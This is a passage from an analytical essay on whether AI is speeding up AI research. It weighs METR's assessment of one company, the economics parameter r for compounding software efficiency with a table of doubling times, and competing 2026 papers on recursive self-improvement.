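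Staff opinion plays a limited part in this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists employee surveys, along with the interviews, among the material METR reviewed. The figure of 1.9 comes from benchmark scores, so it would hold even if every employee misjudged their own productivity. Such errors could affect the 80% more, because METR had to judge what AI had contributed, and people who work with AI every day are an obvious source for that. METR knew the risk from its own developer trial, and in May it had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey (METR, 2026).

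Outsiders can't check how METR weighed this evidence. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, to keep information from other developers. METR could say what kinds of evidence it had seen and that its conclusions depended on them, but readers have to trust its interpretation. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

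Even so, access to internal data made a difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and its general pace had not changed. The unreleased models make that much harder to argue. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the measurement did not simply confirm what they already believed.

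The assessment supports the claim that AI is speeding up AI research at one company. It is weaker evidence about a machine that improves itself, because people still run the process. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw signs that this might come soon. A doubled pace also does not show that gains compound. A company that gave all its programmers a much better tool might work twice as fast from then on without speeding up again.

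### Estimating whether gains compound

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses an approach from economics to describe what compounding would require. It focuses on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Software efficiency has doubled when the same work takes half the computing power.

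Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that software twice as efficient does research twice as fast. If *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, but the research also goes twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is lower, the amount of research needed grows faster than the speed, so each doubling takes longer. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, done at twice the speed, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

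If the first doubling takes a year, small differences in *r* soon matter:

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling, relative to the last | 1.19 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Second doubling | 14.3 months | 12 months | 10.7 months |
| Fifth doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 7.6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 57 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |

With *r* at 1.2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings in just over nine years. That can't happen, so the formula must stop applying at some point, but it doesn't show when.

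Current estimates do not settle which column is right. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). They put considerable weight on values of *r* above 1, but they are very uncertain and their range includes values below 1. The data on research effort and its results are also poor. Suppose efficiency has doubled five times. If total research doubled four times over the same period, *r* is 1.25, but if it doubled six times, *r* is 0.83. An analyst who leaves out part of the research, such as the computing power used in failed experiments, could easily get an estimate on the wrong side of 1.

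The efficiency figures may be just as misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Much of the rest may come from a few innovations that help more as companies train larger models. If so, new ideas may have contributed less to past gains than it appears, and a model that holds computing power fixed might not reproduce those gains.

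Two papers from September 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses estimates under which fully automated research would speed up, with progress becoming ten times as fast as today after software had doubled in quality about 8.5 times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* finds that returns are probably still too low for acceleration to sustain itself.

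The papers can both be right, because the first assumes that AI has taken over all the research, while the second considers what AI contributes now. In the second paper, acceleration sustains itself only if the product of three numbers is greater than 1: how much research improves the technology, how much that improvement raises AI's capabilities, and how much research gains from more capable AI. The paper says there is almost no evidence for one of these numbers, because studies of AI's usefulness don't report capability gains in a suitable form. By its calculation, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made research 15% more productive. A rough look at the last two years suggests that the actual gain from such a step is smaller.

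A company could at least try to measure that 15%, but it would have to assign similar research projects to the two models at random and compare the results. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports on both its researchers' views and outputs such as experiments and benchmark scores, so readers can compare opinion with results.

### Where intuition returns

Mathematics can establish with certainty what follows from a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves that software progress in its model keeps accelerating if and only if a version of *r* is greater than 1. But this result applies to a real company only if the company's research behaves like the model, just as the theorems about stable goals apply only to agents that meet their assumptions.

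The choice of model can decide the answer. The table above assumes that better software speeds up research in proportion. If research also needs large experiments on a fixed number of chips, extra thinking may eventually add almost nothing, and progress will slow down whatever the initial value of *r*. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell that adds another possible limit. Millions of automated researchers would still have to divide up their work and combine the results, and growth models usually leave this out. On the other hand, data about human researchers may be a poor guide to a machine that has ideas no number of people would have had.

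Researchers may choose between these models partly by thinking about their own work. Someone who remembers months without a good idea might conclude that thinking is the bottleneck, while someone who remembers waiting for a turn on the computers might conclude that chips are. Both memories may be accurate, but neither person observed what would have happened with more ideas or more chips. Introspection may therefore have influenced which equations they chose, even if the equations appear not to depend on it.

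A company could test some of these choices experimentally by giving comparable teams different amounts of computing power and AI help, then measuring how much each addition speeds them up. The results would show which resource matters more today, but they would be weaker evidence about fully automated research, where the bottleneck may be different.

The same problem affects forecasts based on METR's result. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That forecast depends mostly on whether the acceleration compounds, which a single doubling of speed doesn't establish. Each improvement may speed up the next, or AI may have taken over the easier parts of research and the rest may prove hard to speed up. Repeated measurements of the same company would help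 distinguish these possibilities, especially if they recorded how much computing power and human work went into each advance.
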